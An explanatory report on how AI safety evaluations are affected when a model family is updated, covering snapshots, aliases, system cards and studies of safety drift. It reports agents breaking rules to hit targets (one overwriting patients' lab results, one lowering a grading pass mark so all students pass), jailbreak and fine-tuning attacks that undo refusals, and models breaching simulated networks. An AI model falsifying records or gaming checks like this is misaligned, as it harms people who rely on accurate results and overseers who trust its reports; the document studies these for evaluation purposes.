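# Re-testing AI models for safety when a model family is updated

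## Model families, versions and what a safety evaluation covers

AI developers test a language model for safety before they release it, and they publish the results under the model's name. What that name covers then changes as the developer trains the model further, sells smaller or stronger models alongside it, or gives it new tools and a new group of users. After such a change, only some of the published results still describe what people are using. Re-testing a model family means working out which results may no longer apply and running those tests again.

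On 6 August 2026, two different models were called GPT-5.6 Sol. Paying users got the newer one in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company offered the new version only in chat because it had tuned it for everyday conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, distinguishes the two as "July" and "August".

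Their scores differed slightly. On biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, the July model gave a safe answer 91.1% of the time and the August model 94.5%. On synthetic cybersecurity prompts, the July model did better, 99.8% to 98.2%. OpenAI called the biology results on par, which seems fair. But a customer who saw a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could not tell from the name which model it referred to.

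### How developers make a model and change it

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. During pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using a smaller, more selective set of data, so that the model follows instructions, reasons before it answers and declines certain requests. Many updates that keep a product's name are further post-training.

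Developers commonly make cheaper models by distillation or quantisation. In distillation, they train a small model, which has its own weights, to imitate the outputs of a large one. In quantisation, they store each of a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and time but rounds the weights slightly.

A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Inference settings control how much computation goes into an answer. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a further "ultra" mode in which several subagents work in parallel. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, OpenAI withdrew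 that version and also edited the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. System prompts are easy to edit, but they change a model's answers less than post-training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model, system prompt, filters, tools and routing. A router selects which model answers a given question. GPT-5 launched with one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI kept retraining it on signals such as users switching models manually. The same question could therefore reach a different model from one month to the next, even if neither model had changed. Filters, usually separate AI classifiers, detect dangerous requests or answers and intervene.

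Two products can differ only in their filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one underlying model under two names, the reverse of OpenAI's use of one name for two models. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by distillation, and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of vetted users, has some of those filters removed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of one model.

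### Names for models and versions

A model family is a group of models that a company sells under one product name. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the three members of the GPT-5.6 family at launch: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable model at lower cost; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Companies use the term differently, and Anthropic's *Models overview* treats all Claude models as one family.

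A snapshot is a set of weights that has its own identifier and does not change after release. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. The format of a name does not reliably show which kind it is, because Anthropic dropped the dates from snapshot names starting with its 4.6 generation. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though its name has the same format as the alias claude-sonnet-4-5.

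A snapshot fixes the model but not the whole system around it. Anthropic warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change, occasionally producing minor differences in behaviour under the same identifier. A silent update is a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

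A successor is a later model that replaces or follows an earlier one in the same family. GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday model before August 2026, was updated in May and again in June, and each update was the successor of the version before. Developers also identify predecessors across family names. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI paired each new model with an older one, such as gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and compared their safety results. Sol models have succeeded each other quickly. GPT-6 Sol followed the two GPT-5.6 Sols in September 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

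A variant is a model or setting that the company offers alongside another in the same family. Some variants, such as Luna, have their own weights. Others are the same model run differently. For example, gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with more computation running in parallel.

An expansion is a new use of a model that the developer has already tested. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and follow up on recurring work by email, text message and Slack. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of that month. In this new use, the model received a stream of mail from strangers and had much longer to act on it.

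### Capability evaluations and behaviour evaluations

Safety tests come in two kinds, and an update can affect them very differently.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, to help judge whether it could enable severe harm. One example is a set of 350 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI watches for scores above 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. Both August models scored above 31%. OpenAI runs such tests at maximum reasoning effort because it wants an upper bound, but it concedes that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability.

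A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it gives an answer that the developer's policy forbids. OpenAI's main test set consists of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and the score is the share of responses that stay within policy. The company runs these tests at the lowest reasoning setting, since most people use the model that way. The August Sol scored 0.959 on violent wrongdoing, but OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the score does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. To estimate failures in ordinary use, OpenAI had the July Sol write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast that about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy.

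Retuning a model for tone and brevity is unlikely to add much to its knowledge of virology, but it may well change how the model talks to someone in distress, because post-training shapes that kind of behaviour. After such an update, the old capability result is often still a decent guide, while the old behaviour result is suspect. The same can be true after an expansion. For dots, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carried over the model's capability ratings and reported new behaviour tests. In one, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded. In another, the agent worked through a chain of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. The share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten, an increase that a test of single tasks would have missed.

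Conversely, more computation or better tools can raise what a model achieves without changing how it behaves. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote about the same amount. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, but wrote much more to get there. Which model is the more capable attacker therefore depends on how much they are allowed to write.

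The two kinds of test are not fully independent, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. Anthropic's 2024 *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* says that the company used internal techniques to get answers without refusals, but that the results might still be too low. On one biology test, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Without corrections like these, an update that only made a model more cautious could appear to have reduced its dangerous abilities.

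### System cards and risk designations

Developers report these tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. An addendum extends an earlier card. Anthropic wrote an addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it regarded the model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. A trigger is a stated condition that calls for new tests or disclosure. Anthropic's trigger for its full test protocol was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of training adjusted for better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not meet this trigger, but the company still ran a range of safety tests.

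Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month, it had corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on dots, an agent product. Anyone citing a figure from such a card needs to give the card's date as well as the model's name.

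The most quoted line in an OpenAI card is usually the risk designation. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates each model in three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" and "Critical" are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. A High rating therefore indicates danger, not a good safety score. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

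A designation is a judgement based on several tests. The August Sol met three of the four indicative thresholds for High in biology but scored 44.14% on the other, which required 54%. OpenAI also designates models High as a precaution, as it did with gpt-5-thinking in 2025, when it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The designations are also broad. Both GPT-5.6 Sols and GPT-6 Sol are High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, whatever else changed between them. Designations this broad will stay the same through many updates, so an unchanged designation is not evidence that the more detailed behaviour scores are unchanged.

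### What one result is evidence of

A test result is evidence about one configuration on one date. The August Sol's score of 0.959 came from a particular snapshot at its lowest reasoning setting, with OpenAI's system-level filters off, using one version of the test and its grader in the summer of 2026. A ChatGPT subscriber has the filters on and may have chosen a higher reasoning setting. The score may still be a good guide to what that subscriber gets, but anyone who uses it that way needs to explain why it applies.

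A carried-over result is a result from one model that a developer uses as evidence about another without running the test again. Its reliability depends on the reason for expecting it to hold for both models. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, on the ground that the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusals, since the weights are the same, but the argument would be weaker for capabilities, because gpt-5-thinking-pro uses extra computation to improve performance. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and similar misconduct and expected Fable 5 to behave much the same, again because the two share a model. That reasoning does not apply to misuse, because Fable's filters are meant to make it respond differently. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the filters kept Fable from making any progress.

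The tester first identifies exactly what the developer tested and what users have now, then decides whether the difference calls for new tests. If it does, the tester chooses which tests to run and which results to carry over, and compares the old and new versions under the same conditions. A worse result on the new version is a regression, which the developer has to fix, guard against or justify. The rating is published last and has to specify the version it describes.

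## Evidence that updates change safety results

Later models in a family often do better than earlier ones on the same safety tests, but not reliably. An overall score can also hide larger changes, because a model may improve on one kind of request and get worse on another.

### Agents under pressure to meet a target

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents break rules to meet a performance target. They wrote 40 scenarios, each a job in a simulated workplace with files and tools. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 to make them eligible. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach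 the target and one that only makes reaching it attractive, so a full test takes 80 runs.

Four AI models graded each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning intentional misconduct. Li and colleagues used the median grade and did not let any model grade its own runs. They then ran the predecessors of nine current models through the same scenarios. From the older model to the newer one, the share of runs with misconduct fell in five families and rose in four.

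| Family | Versions | Old | New | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
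| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The intervals account for chance in which scenarios the benchmark contains. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero, so the tally of five against four means little by itself. The average severity of misconduct fell clearly in three families (GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro). GLM's average grade dropped from 1.96 to 0.92, a much bigger improvement than the change in its misconduct rate suggests.

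The scenarios are synthetic, and no human checked the grades, though in 96.5% of runs at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the agent had misbehaved. The judges graded their own runs somewhat leniently, but counting those votes would have changed the verdict to no misbehavior in only three GPT-5.5 runs and three Grok 4.20 runs, too few to explain either rise. A bigger limitation is that each model did each task only once, with randomness set as low as possible, so the study does not show how much results would vary if repeated. The GPT comparison also skips the releases between 5.1 and 5.5, any of which could have caused the change.

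### Text and images

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Human raters judged how harmful the answers were without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

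| Family | Versions | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4o → 5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral (Mistral) | 12B → Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | VL Plus → Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

For GPT, image and text results moved in opposite directions. Someone who repeated only the text prompts would have judged GPT-5 slightly safer than GPT-4o and missed a threefold rise with images. Qwen showed the reverse pattern, though its rise on text was only two points.

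Some of the increase for GPT and Claude probably comes from fewer refusals. The newer models in both families refused outright much less often, and a refusal automatically gets the lowest harm rating. A model that answers more often has more chances to say something harmful, even if most of its extra answers are fine.

The human ratings are an advantage over studies that rely on AI judges, but 17 people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second. If the second-round raters were stricter, safety would appear to decline. Stricter rating can't be the whole explanation, because Pixtral and Qwen improved in the same round. A bigger problem is that the paper gives two figures for GPT-4o's text-only rate, 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the full results. Its comparison of the generations uses 30%. If 4.3% were correct, GPT's text result would have become much worse instead of slightly better.

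### Old attacks on new models

A developer can save the prompts that got past a model's refusals and try them on its successor. A pass on that test is weak evidence of safety, as results from Google's Gemma family show. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program to search for such prompts on four generations of Gemma. The share of the program's final attacks that drew a harmful answer was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

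Attacks that the program had developed against the other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A tester who used only those attacks would have missed most of the weakness that a new search found. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both repeated attacks from earlier testing and new rounds of automated attacks.

The topics on which Gemma was vulnerable also changed between generations. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. Misinformation attacks succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2, 80% on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4, even though Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall.

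Mitra ran the search only three times per model, which is too few for any difference to be statistically significant, and Gemma 2's results ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Even so, every Gemma 3 run came out worse than every Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run. A small model graded the answers. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the grader had labelled harmful, the larger model gave 34 of them the same label. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times higher.

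Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did better, so adding images does not necessarily make a model less safe. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and the training data and methods may have changed, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

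### Further training on harmless data

Comparisons between model generations involve many changes at once. Fine-tuning experiments isolate one, because the researcher starts with a fixed model and knows exactly what training was added.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the best-known early result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a harmless set of ordinary instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from roughly 5% to more than 30%. Training a model to follow instructions can apparently weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous ones.

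In 2025, Xie, Song and Luo showed that ten harmless examples could be enough to undo a model's refusals. They were designing an attack, so their result shows that this can happen but not that a typical update causes it. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that accumulated experience, like fine-tuning, can weaken safety in agents that keep learning after release.

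A change in safety can persist across versions even when the model's weights stay the same. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Some of its practice tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated, harmless tasks, even after more practice on clean tasks.

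Combining separately tested parts can also invalidate their safety results. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer loads alongside a model to specialise it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging adapters can remove the conditions under which testers found each one safe.

A developer's own update may not be as damaging as the GPT-3.5 experiment, since the developer can include safety examples in the new training and test for losses before release. When OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for conversation in August 2026, the biology and cybersecurity scores described earlier moved by less than four percentage points, one up and one down. The fine-tuning results are a more direct warning for a business that adapts a model to its own data and assumes that the original developer's refusal scores still apply.

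### Quantisation, distillation and extra computation

Moderate quantisation seems to do less harm than careless fine-tuning. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues compared compressed models with the originals on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models quantised to four bits per weight scored about the same as the originals, and some improved on ethics and fairness. At three bits, trustworthiness fell significantly. Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the added risk, so a compressed model that still answers questions well may have lost some of its safeguards.

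A distilled model, the student, may pick up traits from its teacher that the developer did not intend to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher with a certain trait generate number sequences and other apparently unrelated material, then trained students on it. The students acquired the trait, including misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out visible references to it. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training data with no visible sign of a harmful trait is therefore not enough to show that a distilled model is safe.

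Some evidence also shows how far small and large variants differ, however they were produced. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on their workplace scenarios. In each family, the two sizes got the same verdict in 66 of 80 cases. The larger gpt-oss misbehaved in ten cases where the smaller one did not, and the smaller one misbehaved in four where the larger did not. The larger Qwen3.6 behaved better than the smaller one in thirteen cases and worse in one.

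One gpt-oss scenario shows how greater ability can make behaviour worse. The agent had to grade students under a fixed policy, and the school needed 85% of them to pass. The smaller model ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger model read the program's code, found it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until everyone passed. In a Qwen scenario, by contrast, the larger model recommended a scan that a patient with severe abdominal pain might urgently need, even though the cost meant missing its budget target. The smaller model left out the scan to stay within budget.

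Using more computation when answering can make a model harder to manipulate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models more computation while under attack. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Extra computation can also raise scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, as GPT-5.6 Sol's long answers did on ExploitGym. A variant that uses more computation may therefore be better at refusing harmful requests but more dangerous when it complies.

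### Jumps in capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for its hardest network so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run.

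GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The samples are small, but a change from no successes to no failures is hard to attribute to chance.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. But AISI did this for all three models, so the missing safeguards do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

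A score that rises from zero to 100% shows that ability rose a great deal, but not exactly how much. Tests with several levels of difficulty are more informative. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

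Behaviour improved at the same time. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether Astra is safer than Sol depends on what is measured, because Astra is more likely to refuse an attacker but can do much more damage for one who gets past the refusal.

Model names don't reliably indicate where such a jump will occur. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appears to have improved without a change of name. AISI tested an early and a later version on a 32-step network attack, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that successes rose from three in ten attempts to six. That difference could easily be luck. The later version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

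### Predicting which answers will change

Re-testing would take much less work if a developer could predict which answers an update would make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates to small open models, plus one much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They tested knowledge, mathematics and programming, not safety.

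An update can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by just 0.6 percentage points. But the new model got 277 (29.1%) of the old model's 951 correct answers wrong, and it correctly answered about 260 questions that the old model had gotten wrong. In another update, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

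Some of these lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which an update can easily change, since the old Llama model got only about a third of these questions right. On simpler school mathematics, four of the five updated models got wrong between 2.6% and 8.1% of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly, while the updated Mistral model got 23.6% wrong.

Sheng and Lu tried several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far the update had shifted either the probabilities the model gave to possible words or its internal representation of the text. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a spoiled answer as riskier than one that had stayed correct, so random guessing would score 0.5.

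Confidence worked well on the hard multiple-choice questions, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85. For harder mathematics and for programming, shifts in probability more often added useful information, but the best sign varied between updates. Combining several signs rarely beat using the best one alone. Low confidence from the old model did not reliably identify the spoiled answers, especially in programming, so these were not simply its answers to the questions it had found hardest.

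All of these signs except the old model's confidence require running the new model on the question, or at least having it process the same text. They could help a developer decide which answers a human should check first, but they cannot justify leaving a question out of the test. Sheng and Lu did not study refusals, and there is not yet good reason to assume that the same signs would work for them.

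AI graders change in much the same way. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades for search results with those of human assessors. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time and GPT-5 mini 35.6%. Under another, GPT-4o mini matched it 39.0% of the time and GPT-5 mini 45.1%. If a developer updates the grader together with the model under test, an apparent change in safety may come from the grader.

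### Updates that change little

Many updates produce either no clear change or a clear improvement. In seven of the nine families that Li and colleagues tested, chance could explain the difference in misconduct. Claude Opus went from one bad run to none. But a study of this size can miss a substantial change. Kimi's misconduct rate rose by 1.2 points, but the data would also fit an improvement of 11 points or a decline of 15.

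Small samples can also produce a false regression. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares models on emotional-support conversations. An early draft reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.629 points worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice on the study's scale. Only four scenarios were common to both models. When the researchers tested both on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 did better.

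Most families in that study improved with each generation. GPT-5 was the exception because its score for holding back advice fell sharply, even though its overall score followed the upward trend.

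## Linking test results to the model that users get

A customer who reads a safety score needs to know which model was tested and whether they are now using the same one. Developers usually give enough detail to roughly identify the tested model. It is much harder for outsiders to confirm that they are using it, because providers can move a name to a new model, and the same model can behave differently in a chat product, an API or a cloud service.

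### What to record with a test result

A change to any part of the configuration can change a score, so a traceable result needs all of these details:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | A product name or alias may point to a different model next month |
| Date and time | A provider can change the software around a fixed snapshot |
| Route to the model | The developer's API, its chat product and a cloud host may use different filters or numerical precision |
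| Reasoning effort and length limit | A model can behave well when it reasons first and badly when it does not |
| System prompt | Standing instructions affect answers without any change to the weights |
| Filters, and whether safeguards were on | Results without safeguards describe the model, not what the public gets |
| Tools | Tools extend what a model can do and expose it to text from strangers |

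Testers need to record the date of each test even if the model identifier is fixed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, advise businesses to log the model identifier, the prompt version and a timestamp for every test. They cite three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The identifier stayed the same, so a tester who had recorded only the identifier could not have worked out later whether the errors had affected a score.

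System prompts can change without warning too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using Grok on X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Outsiders usually can't see the system prompt or the filters. They should record both as unknown, so that nobody later assumes they stayed the same.

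### How the link breaks

The model behind an alias can change often and substantially. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company upgraded the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" ten times between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Two of these upgrades, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, came a week apart. The March 2025 upgrade raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

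A model name that includes a version number can still point to different models over time. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" pointed to a preview model in April 2026, to a version with new post-training from 31 July, and to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture, from 10 September. The July update applied only to the API, so for a time a test through the API would have measured a different model from the one in DeepSeek's app.

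DeepSeek published each of these updates with a date in its log, so a customer who read it could tell that an old safety result no longer applied. But the log mostly reports scores for coding, mathematics and similar skills and includes no refusal rates, so it gives little idea of how the safety results might have changed.

Anthropic's aliases used to move in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic said it typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it recommended specific versions for products that needed consistent behaviour.

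Re-pointing an API name to a different model can change safety test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that OpenAI could re-point. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

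The link between test results and a specific model version can also be missing from the start. The GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API lists dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar problem. On the model's developer page, OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but it lists only one name, gpt-5.6-sol, with no date. That name presumably refers to the July model, since the August one runs only in ChatGPT, but customers have to infer this.

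Chat products are even harder to trace. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its change log for developers. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web interface, they could identify the model only by its displayed name and the time of the test.

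One model may also have several names. GPT-5.5 Instant was "Chat-latest" in OpenAI's API and "GPT-chat-latest" on Microsoft's service (Moneypenny, 2026, *Introducing OpenAI's newest chat model in Microsoft Foundry*).

The same model name can refer to different deployed systems. Many customers reach models through inference hosts, companies that run models from several developers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure OpenAI by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose what precision it uses. AWS Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A safety result from a developer's API may therefore not apply to the model that a host's customers use.

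### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, chat products, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They also scored seven inference hosts on four further questions.

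One person scored the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source. The evidence has more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched current and archived documentation for a counterexample.

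The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got 22 but came slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. These totals combine very different things, such as safety reporting and the notice a company gives before retiring a model. The individual answers are more useful:

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
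|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

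Most of these companies therefore publish real safety results, but they don't connect them well to the model that users get. Only Anthropic names the tested snapshot, and it does so only partially. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Taking the highest score is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it means that those figures may not belong to the model customers use.

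The zero for outside confirmation reflects a strict standard. To meet it, a company would have to let outsiders check that the weights, system prompt and filters match those it tested. An API reply normally includes the model's name, but users have to trust the provider that the name is accurate. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. A customer who trusts that promise can connect a result to a model reasonably well, but the promise doesn't give an auditor proof. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score shows a lack of checkable disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

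Replicate, one of the hosts, already provides part of the solution. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a code computed from the version's files that changes if the files change. Old versions stay available under their hashes, so a tester can record the hash with a result and later call the same version. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, because an ordinary answer doesn't show what produced it. Cryptographic proofs could show this, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

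Six hosts scored a total of three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of individual models, even though precision can affect a model's behaviour.

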